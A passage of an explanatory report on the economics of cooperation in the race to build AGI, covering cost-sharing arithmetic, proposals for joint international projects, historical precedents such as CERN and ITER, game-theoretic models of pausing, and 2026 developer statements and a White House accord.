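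According to the University of Chicago's account of the work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Switzerland is pursuing something like their cautious public project. This probably refers to Apertus, an AI model that two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, with its weights, training data and methods open to everyone. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and learned from about 15 trillion fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. At the same assumed chip speed and rental price, the final training run would have cost about $14 million.

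Apertus shows that a small country can afford a public model, but not that it can influence a race for AGI. Private developers have no reason to slow down for a competitor that cannot overtake them. At the end of 2025, renting frontier-scale computing for a year would have cost about $10 billion, roughly twice the entire Genesis commitment.

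## When rivals gain by paying for one project together

Frontier AI costs more each year than most governments have been willing to spend on it alone, so proposals to share the cost are common. Private developers could share it too, but their willingness would depend on how much sharing saves compared with what each expects to win alone.

### The arithmetic of sharing a bill

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth V. Each has to spend F, and the leader wins with probability p. If they race, the leader expects pV − F and the laggard expects (1 − p)V − F. A joint project costs F only once, and each pays half. If the leader receives a share s of the prize, it expects sV − F/2, so it joins if

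s ≥ p − F/(2V).

The laggard joins if its own share, 1 − s, is at least (1 − p) − F/(2V).

The more a project costs, the wider the range of splits that leave both rivals better off than racing. Suppose the prize is worth V = 100, the leader would win a race with probability p = 0.7, and each project costs F = 20. The leader then expects 50 from racing and the laggard expects 10. If they split the cost of one project equally, both do better when the leader's share of the prize is between 60 and 80 percent. At 70 percent, the leader expects 60 and the laggard 20, so each gains half of the 20 they save together. If F is only 2, the range shrinks to 69–71 percent.

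This stops being true once racing would cost the laggard more than it expects to win. At F = 30, the laggard expects to break even by racing, and the range is at its widest, from 55 to 85 percent. At F = 35, the laggard would expect to lose 5, so it stays out. The leader then gets the whole prize for 35, and a joint project would save nothing because only one project is being built. Cost therefore encourages pooling when it burdens both developers but isn't high enough to make either drop out.

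Sunk costs narrow the range, so rivals have more to save if they start talking early. If both developers in the example have already spent half of their 20, a merger saves only the remaining 10, and the range shrinks to 65–75 percent.

F should cover all spending that a joint project would make unnecessary, including what developers spend only to outdo each other. It should exclude research that the joint project would still have to pay for.

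### What closes the room for a deal

Each side bargains on its own estimate of the odds. If the leader puts its chance at 80 percent and the laggard its own at 45, their claims add up to 125 percent. They can agree only if the total is no more than 120 percent at F = 20, or 102 percent at F = 2, so they fail to agree in both cases. Showing each other their unreleased models might settle the argument, but would also give away the secrets they are bargaining over.

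Part of the prize may be impossible to divide, such as the final say over what an AGI does. Suppose control is worth 40 of the 100 and the other 60 is money. The leader can keep control and take 30 of the money, which still gives a 70:30 split. But if control is worth 90, whoever lacks it gets at most 10, and in the main example the laggard needs at least 20. A company might accept extra cash to make up the difference, but a government that fears the other side's AGI might refuse any amount.

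A partner can also pay its half and secretly keep its own project going. Suppose the secret project costs another 20 and has the same chance of beating the joint project as its owner had of beating its rival. A laggard with a 25 percent share then has a 30 percent chance of gaining the other 75, which is worth 22.5, more than the secret project costs. The laggard needs a share of at least a third to stay honest, and the leader needs about 71 percent. These shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no split keeps both partners honest without inspection or penalties. Such a split exists only if F is at least p(1 − p)V, which is 21 in this example. If a partner can reuse the joint project's results, its secret project costs less and it has more reason to cheat.

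Outsiders can gain more from a merger than the partners do. Suppose three equal developers compete for a prize of V = 100, and each project costs F = 20. Each developer expects a profit of about 13 from racing. If two merge and their joint project is no stronger than either was alone, it wins half the time. Each partner then expects 15, while the outsider expects 30, so each of the three would like the other two to merge. At F = 10, the same merger would leave the partners worse off than racing. If the partners' strengths add up, so that the joint project wins two times in three, then at F = 20 each partner expects about 23 and the outsider still expects 13.

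### When cooperation means more research

So far the joint project has done a fixed amount of work. In 1988, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published what became the standard model of how cooperation changes the amount of research. Two firms spend on research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. A fraction β (beta) of each firm's cost reduction reaches its rival through spillover. If each firm sets its research budget alone, its own research lowers unit cost by

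x = (2 − β)m/[K − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they set their budgets together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers, the amount is

x = (1 + β)m/[K − (1 + β)²].

Here m is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the initial unit cost, and K is larger when research is more expensive. For m = $100 and K = 9, each firm's research cuts unit cost by these amounts:

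| Spillover (β) | Budgets set separately | Budgets set together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $28.60 | $12.50 |
| 0.5 | $22.20 | $22.20 |
| 1 | $14.30 | $40.00 |

Firms that decide together how much research to do consider how it affects each other's profits. When little knowledge spills over, a firm's research mainly takes customers from its rival, so firms that decide together do less of it. When most knowledge spills over, research mainly helps a rival that has not paid for it, so they do more. In this model, cooperation starts to raise research when half of the knowledge spills over, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions about demand.

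Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang (1992) distinguished two forms of cooperation, sharing results and setting budgets together. In their model, firms that share all their results but still choose their own budgets make less progress than firms that share nothing, because each relies on the others' work. Firms that share results and also set budgets together make the most progress.

The table shows how large that effect can be. Two firms that work separately and in secret each lower their costs by $28.60. If they share everything and budget together, each benefits from both firms' work and lowers its costs by $80. A full merger of research, which most proposals for a joint AGI project involve, is therefore the arrangement most likely to speed research up.

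An AGI race differs from this model in two ways. First, the prize may be fixed, with one developer taking all of it. Research would then be worth less to the developers as a group than to each alone, so a joint budget could be much smaller. Second, an AGI race could cause a catastrophe, which the model leaves out. A joint project without outside rivals could slow down without losing its lead, as the lone laboratory in Gan's model does, but the partners would still have to choose to do so.

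### A fee for speeding up

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes an intermediary meant to let laboratories cooperate without bringing the dangers of AI closer. The intermediary would find laboratories whose computing power, data or discoveries fit together, arrange a deal and charge a fee, which it would spend on safety research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others.

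The proposal builds on Tan's model, in which developers deploy AGI once its value passes a threshold. A deal between two laboratories worth V₁ and V₂ adds (k − 1)(V₁ + V₂) to their combined value, where k measures how well their resources fit together. The threshold stays where it was, so they reach it sooner and have less time for safety work. The fee that covers the extra danger is

r = λe^(−λτ) · D · 2(k − 1)/μ.

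D is the loss from a disaster, λ (lambda) is the speed of safety research, τ (tau) is the number of years of safety work before deployment, and μ (mu) is the yearly growth in AGI's value. The last fraction is how many years earlier deployment comes, and λe^(−λτ) is how much each of those years would have lowered the risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories are worth $1 trillion each and a deal raises the value of each by 2 percent, or $40 billion in total. If AGI's value grows by 50 percent a year, deployment comes about a month sooner. With λ = 0.2 and five years of safety work, the chance of a disaster rises by about 0.6 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion, the fee is $29 billion and the laboratories still gain from the deal. At $10 trillion, the fee rises to $59 billion, which is more than the deal adds, so they refuse it.

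A better match would not help, because a higher k raises the gain and the fee in the same proportion. In this example, laboratories accept the correct fee only if a disaster would cost less than about $6.8 trillion. A global catastrophe would probably cost far more, since world output is over $100 trillion a year. The laboratories would then make no deals, which would avoid the speed-up but leave the safety fund with nothing. A lower fee would attract deals but would not cover the harm they do. The paper instead assumes that large laboratories gain far more from cooperating than they would pay under any reasonable fee.

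Even a well-funded intermediary could fail if its safety research also made AI more capable. The paper finds that above a critical level of this leakage, no number of deals makes the fund grow fast enough to outpace the race. In a stricter version of the calculation, a very large number of deals does harm at any level of leakage. The paper proposes funding only work whose results are nearly unrelated to general gains on AI tests. It concedes that there is no agreed way to judge this for research into the inner workings of models, which is a large part of safety research.

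Laboratories that have met through the intermediary could make their next deal without it. The intermediary would respond by shutting them out of future deals. According to the paper, this threat should work well in a small group that deals repeatedly. It is weaker close to AGI, when a laboratory may expect few future deals. American and Chinese laboratories could rarely take part together, because export controls and investment rules already block most such cooperation.

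### Who pays, who controls and who gets the results

The main proposals for shared AGI projects answer these three questions differently:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who controls | Who gets the results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | Governments | Member states | Members or the public | No joint AGI laboratory; Europe is buying shared computing |
| Multinational AGI consortium | Member states | The consortium | Members | Proposal |
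| "Intelsat for AGI" | Members, by equity | Mainly the United States | Shareholders and cooperating countries | Proposal |
| Middle-power coalition | Mid-sized states | Those states | Those states | No announced frontier project |
| Open global investment | Investors anywhere | A company and its host government | Shareholders and tax authorities | Partly in place |
| OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause | The developer that stops | The developer it helps | Not specified | Missing from OpenAI's 2026 principles |

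#### Projects run by states

In a "CERN for AI", governments would jointly fund a large research centre that none could easily afford alone, as they do with the European physics laboratory. Proposals range from a centre for trustworthy AI to a project to build AGI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that such a project could move as fast as a company or keep its secrets when its staff come from many countries. He also points out that it would not stop others from racing.

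In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational AGI consortium whose member states would ban all other advanced AI development. This would stop outsiders from gaining when rivals merge, but only if every capable state joined or obeyed the ban. Most of this effect would come from the ban, which would be just as hard to agree on without a joint project.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers the most detailed design. It follows the model of Intelsat, an international consortium set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and eight other founding countries would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that stop training frontier models, and the rest would be for sale. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

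The United States would control everyday decisions, which makes the plan easier for it to accept. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. To divide control physically, every founder would also hold a switch that could shut down the data centres, and the trained model would be encrypted in parts so that it could run only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Nobody has tested these measures on a project of this kind, and a host state with soldiers at the data centre might find a way around them.

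Under this plan, the United States would spend more than it would on an ordinary frontier training run. Forethought wants runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be, to put the project far ahead of any competitor. If the United States paid 52 percent, its bill would be about 1.6 or 5.2 times that of an ordinary run. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead large enough to allow pauses later. If a serious rival kept up, AGI would still come sooner, but the project would not have the lead it needed to pause.

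Middle powers, countries such as Canada, Japan and Germany that have money and expertise but no leading developer, could pool their resources without the United States. Threatening to race would give them little leverage. A coalition with a 10 percent chance of winning a prize of 100 would lose money by racing at F = 20, so nobody would pay it to stop. It could bargain better with things that the leaders need. Forethought suggests that countries essential to making chips could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that produce them. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

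States and companies could also cooperate without building anything together. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposal by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe for an "AI cartel" that would enforce standards for telling military systems from civilian ones. Companies might join to win government customers and avoid being shut out of markets. But the members would keep their own projects, so they would still pay for duplicate research.

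#### Buying shares in the leader

Under Bostrom's alternative, open global investment, ordinary companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments everywhere can buy their shares. The host government regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. Bostrom argues that this is quicker to set up than a new international body and fairer than a national project. An American state project would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He estimates that such a project would have a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, of about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership.

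He also expects that a rival with a stake in the leader would be less eager to race. In the two-developer example, a laggard that owns no shares in the leader gains 10 by racing. If it owns 20 percent, it gets 20 by staying out and expects 24 from racing, so it gains only 4. It stops racing once it owns a third. If F is 2 instead of 20, it would need to own more than 93 percent before it stopped. Shareholding therefore discourages racing most when the race is expensive, which is also when there is more room for a joint project.

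Bostrom's illustrative limit on any one country's holding is also 20 percent. The example treats shares as a claim on the whole prize, but shares would not protect a state from another state's military power. Bostrom accepts that China and other rivals would not give up their own projects for shares now, and claims only that they might race less urgently.

The model has two versions, one with a single leading company and one with several. In the first, the host government could end the race at home by holding back competitors or letting the leader buy them. In the second, investors fund the competitors, which is close to the present situation. Anthropic's first public share sale, in November, was the largest ever, according to Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). The company expected to keep about $117 billion from this sale and a concurrent private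 one, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). That is more than twice what OpenAI has committed to computing for the year.

Google, a direct competitor, was among the buyers. It paid about $10 billion, Zinner reports, and in return Anthropic can request $10 billion less in financing from Google later. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, also invested, and Fitzgerald (2026) describes its gains in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*. These investments spread the profits more widely, as Bostrom hopes. But Google still builds its own models, its new shares carry no votes, and Anthropic has more money to race with. Buying existing shares from other investors would spread ownership without giving a developer new funds.

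#### A promise to stop and help

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the only well-known promise by a leading developer to join a rival. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the example, a laggard that kept such a promise would give up an expected profit of 10 and receive nothing in return. A developer that is far behind gives up the least by withdrawing, but its withdrawal also makes the least difference.

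In April 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, published new principles that omit the promise, as Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* notes. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only that OpenAI will at times have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He does not say whether the new principles replace the charter. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's change of corporate structure, lists the promise in its *November update* as having survived that change along with the rest of the charter.

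Even if the promise still stands, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and its investors would have a strong interest in that decision. The promise is best read as a statement of intent, and a weaker one than it was in 2018.

### What earlier joint projects achieved

Rivals have often paid for research together, but usually when being first was worth little on its own.

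| Project | Approximate cost | Who shared it | Reward for being first alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | 5 billion Swiss francs | European states, with outside contributions | Scientific prestige |
| ITER, a fusion reactor | Over €20 billion so far planned | EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States | Small, since members share the technology |
| SEMATECH, chip manufacturing | $200 million a year at first | 14 American companies and their government | Small, since it worked on shared tools |
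| Human Genome Project | $3 billion | Mainly American and British public and charitable funders | Patents and paid access to data |

CERN is a good example of cost pushing a rival towards a joint project. Congress cancelled America's own collider in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, because the estimated total had passed $11 billion. The United States then contributed $531 million to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income. The laboratory publishes its results, which are easy to share because a discovery is just as useful to the countries that did not make it.

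The United States, China and Russia are all helping to build the ITER fusion reactor, so it seems like a hopeful precedent for AGI. The European Union pays about 45 percent of construction and the six other members about 9 percent each, and all of them have access to the technology. Each member wants its own industry to gain experience, so they build many of the parts at home, which has made the reactor harder to assemble and manage. In 2006 they expected to spend about €5 billion and switch it on in 2016. They now plan to start research in 2034.

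Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by 2025, and several ITER members, including China, run large programmes of their own. So ITER has not prevented parallel work, which nobody had to hide. An AGI project as slow as ITER would be irrelevant long before it finished, unless its members had also agreed to stop all other AGI work.

Direct competitors can share the cost of research while keeping some of their work secret. American chip makers did this through SEMATECH, a consortium they founded in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japan. The American government paid about half the cost. Members did not want to reveal their manufacturing methods, so SEMATECH concentrated on the equipment that all of them bought. Micron and LSI Logic left in 1992. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that membership reduced a company's total research spending by about 9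 percent, which suggests that it cut duplicate work. For AI developers, the equivalent would be joint work on safety tests or security, with each company keeping its models to itself.

Of these four projects, only the Human Genome Project faced a rival that hoped to own much of the result. In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million, a tenth of the public budget. It planned to sell access to its data, and it could also use the public project's data, which the project's laboratories released within a day. The public project responded by moving its target from 2005 to 2003 and promising a rough draft before then. Talks about working together failed in early 2000, largely over access to the data, but the two sides announced their drafts together that June.

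Celera, an outsider, copied part of the pooled project's work, spent much less and made everyone hurry. The project's public release of its data also kept Celera from gaining exclusive control of the whole genome. The economist Heidi Williams found that genes Celera had sequenced first, and kept under its own terms for a time, attracted 20 to 30 percent less subsequent research and development. Rapid publication would be a much riskier way to prevent exclusive control of AGI, because a harmful user could copy the results as easily as a scientist could.

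The atomic bomb was closer to a winner-takes-all prize than any of these examples. Britain agreed in 1943 to merge its work with the American project, and sent scientists to help. After the war, the Americans held the laboratories and factories, and in 1946 Congress ended most of the sharing. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. This history would give a junior partner in an AGI project hosted by another country good reason to insist on holding part of the system.

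### Europe's gigafactories and what they pool

The European Union has the largest pooled public plan for AI computing in 2026. On July 30, the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI gigafactories, up from the four or five it had first planned. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called the programme "akin to a CERN for AI" when she announced it in 2025. Its budget has since grown to about €30 billion, with €10 billion to come from the Union and its member states and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

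Most of that money is not yet certain. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Union has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, and that more would depend on its next long-term budget. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that eighteen states have signed an agreement to buy computing together. The selection of builders is still under way. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists deadlines of December 3, 2026 and February 4, 2027, after an extension in November.

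Open Future describes four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, or 600,000 in total. If each chip did the work of two or three H100s, the seven sites together would have the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.8 million H100s. That is at best about as many as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, and OpenAI will have far more by the time the sites open.

The gigafactories also differ from CERN in what they pool, which is the purchase of computing time. Private consortia will build and run them, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) explains that the public partners will jointly buy time for public and private users. Those users will train their own models and keep their own results. The programme therefore lowers the entry cost for many separate developers without merging them. If it affects the race at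 all, it is more likely to add competitors than to remove any.

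## Whether a few developers can agree to slow down

Developers could keep their projects separate and still agree to slow down, which would save money and give safety research more time. But each would gain by speeding up while the others held back. A high entry cost might help, because fewer developers would have to agree and each would have fewer others to watch.

### Why small numbers help

Economists study such agreements with repeated games, in which the same firms meet again and again and can punish a breach later. Suppose N equal developers earn $100 billion between them in each period as long as they all keep to a slow pace. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole $100 billion until the others notice, which is one period. After that everyone races, and competition uses up all the profit. Let δ (delta) be the weight a developer gives to a dollar in the next period compared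 with a dollar now. Keeping the agreement is worth (100/N)/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 100, so each developer keeps it only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

When an agreement has more members, each gets a smaller share of the profit, but the gain from cheating stays the same. The weight δ also falls when a breach takes longer to notice. The table shows how long a breach could stay hidden before the agreement failed, in two cases. The first assumes that developers discount the future by 10 percent a year. The second adds a 50 percent chance each year that the race ends and nobody can punish a breach.

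| Developers | Lowest δ that works | Longest hidden breach | Longest if the race may end | Pairs that must watch each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.9 years | 10.5 months | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 years | 3.4 months | 10 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 years | 1.6 months | 45 |

Five developers could probably notice a secret data centre within two years. Noticing a secret training run within three months is much harder.

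### What can break an agreement

The condition assumes that cheating brings in no more than one period's profit. With five developers and δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth $200 billion to each, which is more than the $100 billion a developer would get by breaching it. But if a breach would win AGI, and AGI is worth $900 billion, δ has to be at least 0.98 for the agreement to hold. Even with two developers, it would have to be about 0.94. If AGI also made the winner too powerful to punish, no value of δ would be high enough.

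A known end to the race causes a similar problem. If everyone expects the next generation of systems to be the last, nobody has a reason to hold back during it, so nobody has much reason to hold back now. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that very rapid progress may have this effect, because it makes a repeated game more like a single round.

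New entrants can also undo an agreement. In the raffle with an entry fee, a prize of $900 billion and an entry cost of $36 billion support five developers. If those five agreed to spend almost nothing on competing, a sixth that could join on equal terms would pay $36 billion to enter and expect $150 billion in return. Developers would keep entering until there were 25 of them. If the five instead resumed racing as soon as anyone entered, the sixth would expect only $25 billion, less than the entry cost, and would stay out. An entry cost of $36 billion protects the agreement only if newcomers believe the five's threat to race. An entry cost of $150 billion or more would keep the sixth out even without that threat.

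Some potential entrants have already paid much of the cost. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months, so if only the leaders paused for a year, their followers could catch up. The followers would probably slow down somewhat too, since they would have fewer new results to learn from.

### Seeing a rival stop

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies two firms that advance their technology at a fixed speed until they stop for good. How quickly each firm notices the other's actions is central to the paper. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and each firm keeps earning from what it has built.

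Suppose each firm can immediately see when the other stops. As the hazard grows, it eventually exceeds the rate at which a firm could raise its profits by moving ahead alone. From then on, each firm will stop if its rival does. Both firms know this, so either can stop first without being left behind, and neither goes beyond this point.

The point at which firms stop can still be very dangerous. In one example, the market grows with the technology and a firm's share depends on its lead. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values, and time counted in years, a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 years, when the cumulative chance of disaster would be 44 percent. Two active rivals would stop together after about 3.5 years, at 78 percent. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument extends to more than two firms. With five firms and the same rule for dividing the market,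 the upper limit on the stopping point is about 4.3 years, at 89 percent.

If a firm stops and its rival learns of this late, the firm that stopped loses ground in the meantime and the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In another example, the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 years. At a hazard of 0.6, or a 45 percent chance within a year, the threshold is seven years. If the delay is shorter than the threshold, both firms eventually stop, but they go somewhat too far because each would rather stop second.

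Trust turns out to be a bigger obstacle. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops, whatever happens. With a hazard of 1 a year and an average delay of two years, the formulas give three outcomes:

| Each firm's estimate of the chance that its rival is willing to stop | What happens between two willing firms |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither ever stops |
| 9–17% | Both stop at once, or neither ever does |
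| Above 17% | Never stopping becomes less likely as trust grows |

If the estimate is 50 percent, two willing firms have at most about a 4 percent chance of racing forever. Such a low level of trust is enough here only because the technology is so dangerous that racing is nearly worthless. At a hazard of 0.6, the middle row disappears, and two willing firms always race forever if the estimate is below 38 percent.

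Where trust is very low, a modest improvement in monitoring might make cooperation harder. Suppose the hazard is again 1 a year and each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If it takes three years on average to learn whether a rival has stopped, the two can stop together at an agreed date. If it takes one year, they cannot, because each prefers to keep going and check whether the other has stopped. If it takes six months, stopping becomes possible again, since a firm that goes first can expect a willing rival to follow soon.

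### Pausing, resuming and hiding progress

Real developers can pause and restart, so Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than development at full speed. Pacing in this model means keeping development level with safety research. There is no danger while the most capable system stays within what safety research can handle. Once a system exceeds that limit, the danger lasts until safety research catches up, even if both firms pause.

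In this model, a firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. Safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed. If the hazard is below

(1 − g)(α − β),

both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, and no agreement to pace forever can hold. If it is above

(1 − g)α,

a firm does better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never does, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. For α = 2 and β = 1, profits grow 2.7-fold a year when both firms race. If the hazard stays constant whenever capability is beyond the safe limit, these are the ranges, given as the chance of disaster within a year:

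| Speed of safety research | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | Below 39% | 39–63% | Above 63% |
| Nine-tenths of full speed | Below 10% | 10–18% | Above 18% |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth when they advance no faster than that research. In Gan's model, by contrast, laboratories respond to better safety research by speeding up. The results differ partly because Gan's laboratories cannot reward or punish one another over time.

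In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had also raced. This small loss is enough to keep the leader racing. A threat to race forever after any breach can sustain pacing here, because each firm would race if the other did. If capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the firms may race even when the table allows only pacing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long.

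Secrecy weakens the threat, because a firm that can develop a model internally for some time before anyone else sees it can build a lead that its rival cannot undo. Fudenberg and Koh use a steep discount rate in their figures. At that rate, and with safety research at half speed, the agreement survives a delay of only about one month if the yearly chance of disaster is 45 percent, about two and a half months if it is 50 percent, and about seven months if it is 59 percent. More patient firms could tolerate longer delays. Anthropic kept its first Claude model unreleased for more than half a year, so delays of this length are realistic. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, inside the companies to report on progress before release.

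Neither paper tests whether expensive development makes cooperation easier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes no direct cost of development, *Racing to Ruin* does not vary such a cost, and both focus on two firms. A small addition to the second model suggests that the effect depends on whether slowing down saves money. Suppose racing costs each firm a fifth of its profits and pacing costs a tenth, with safety research again at half speed. Both firms then prefer pacing once the yearly chance of disaster is above 20 percent, instead of 39 percent. If they have already committed to spending the full fifth at either speed, the threshold stays at 39 percent.

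Many developers are closer to the second case. Anthropic, for example, would still owe much of the $895.4 billion it has promised to spend if it slowed down, and it would need growing revenue to pay it. A high cost may therefore make an agreement attractive before developers sign contracts and harder to accept afterwards.

### Offering technology in return for restraint

A leading developer may be able to give a laggard a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard gives up its own research and the leader shares some of its discoveries. For each new discovery, the leader hands over an older one, so the gap between them never changes. If either breaks the deal, both go back to acting on their own. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader can be sure of reaching transformative AI first. Both face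 fewer accidents because only the leader is trying new things.

Paying a laggard to stop research often works less well than sharing technology with it. A laggard that takes the money and stops falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer has a reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the start. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard can still return to the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement.

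In one worked example from Stafford and Trager, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to try to overtake it. If it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather keep its discoveries and risk a race. When they make losing the race less harmful, the deal fails whatever the gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of deal easier, the opposite of their effect in the simple repeated game.

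The model fixes the cost of research at 1 per period and does not vary it. Its payoffs imply that a laggard far behind in this example would still gain from doing research at three times that cost, but not at four times. A large enough rise in cost would therefore make a distant laggard give up without a deal, while a smaller rise might only make it more willing to accept one.

Stafford and Trager find that some deals can work even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. This is more likely when transformative AI is a long way off or when accidents are common or severe, because the laggard then gains little from secret research. They also find deals that can work when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, if the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. But a run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard cannot tell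 whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager show that many states would not accept the treaty until it promised them this technology. How much the sharing contributed to restraint is harder to judge, because security guarantees also discouraged states from building weapons, and some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue a bomb. Sharing AI technology has the same weakness, since most knowledge that helps a laggard build useful systems would also help it return to the race.

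#### What makes restraint worthwhile

Askell and colleagues, who wrote their paper at OpenAI, describe the conditions for cooperation more generally. A developer that expects its rival to show restraint with probability p should do the same if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Let a be a developer's payoff if both it and its rival hold back, b if only the developer does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Five changes make the developer more willing to hold back: more trust in its rival, a larger gain from holding back together, a smaller loss from holding back alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a rival that holds back, and a worse outcome when neither does.

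Suppose two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. A developer gets 10 if both hold back, 8 if it races while its rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Holding back is then worthwhile if the developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If holding back alone meant losing 4 instead of getting 0, it would need to be more than 75 percent sure. If racing while its rival held back brought in 12 instead of 8, it would do better to race however sure it was, unless contracts, inspections or penalties changed the payoffs.

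Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading developers are close together, because a small breach of an agreement could put one of them ahead. High costs may leave few developers, which makes cooperation easier, but they do not ensure wide gaps in capability between them. The frontier now has few developers, but at least four were within five points of one another at the top of Epoch AI's capability index in May 2026.

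### What developers have said and signed

Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a joint pause in January 2026, and others at frontier AI companies also wanted a slower race. In July, 1,386 employees of these companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. This is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

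In September, Amodei published *We must pace the frontier*, an essay calling for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. The four men represent all but one of the five developers with frontier-scale computing. In terms of the models, their statements may increase trust a little, but developers give up nothing by making them, and they do not help anyone detect a breach. A developer that planned to keep racing would have an obvious reason to say the same thing.

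The White House accord followed on September 29, when Trump signed it with senior executives from six companies, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The six companies include all five developers that had frontier-scale computing at the end of 2025, so the small size of the field probably helped to get them all to sign.

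*Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for four layers of controls. Companies are to set up internal controls on their AI systems and have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the controls work as intended. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the auditors and receive their reports. These steps are voluntary, though the text says it may "make sense to codify" them into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would join a committee to oversee it.

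None of these steps limits the speed of development, the size of training runs or the computing power a company may use, so the accord does not slow the race, as Gan points out. Basu summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. At the same meeting, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

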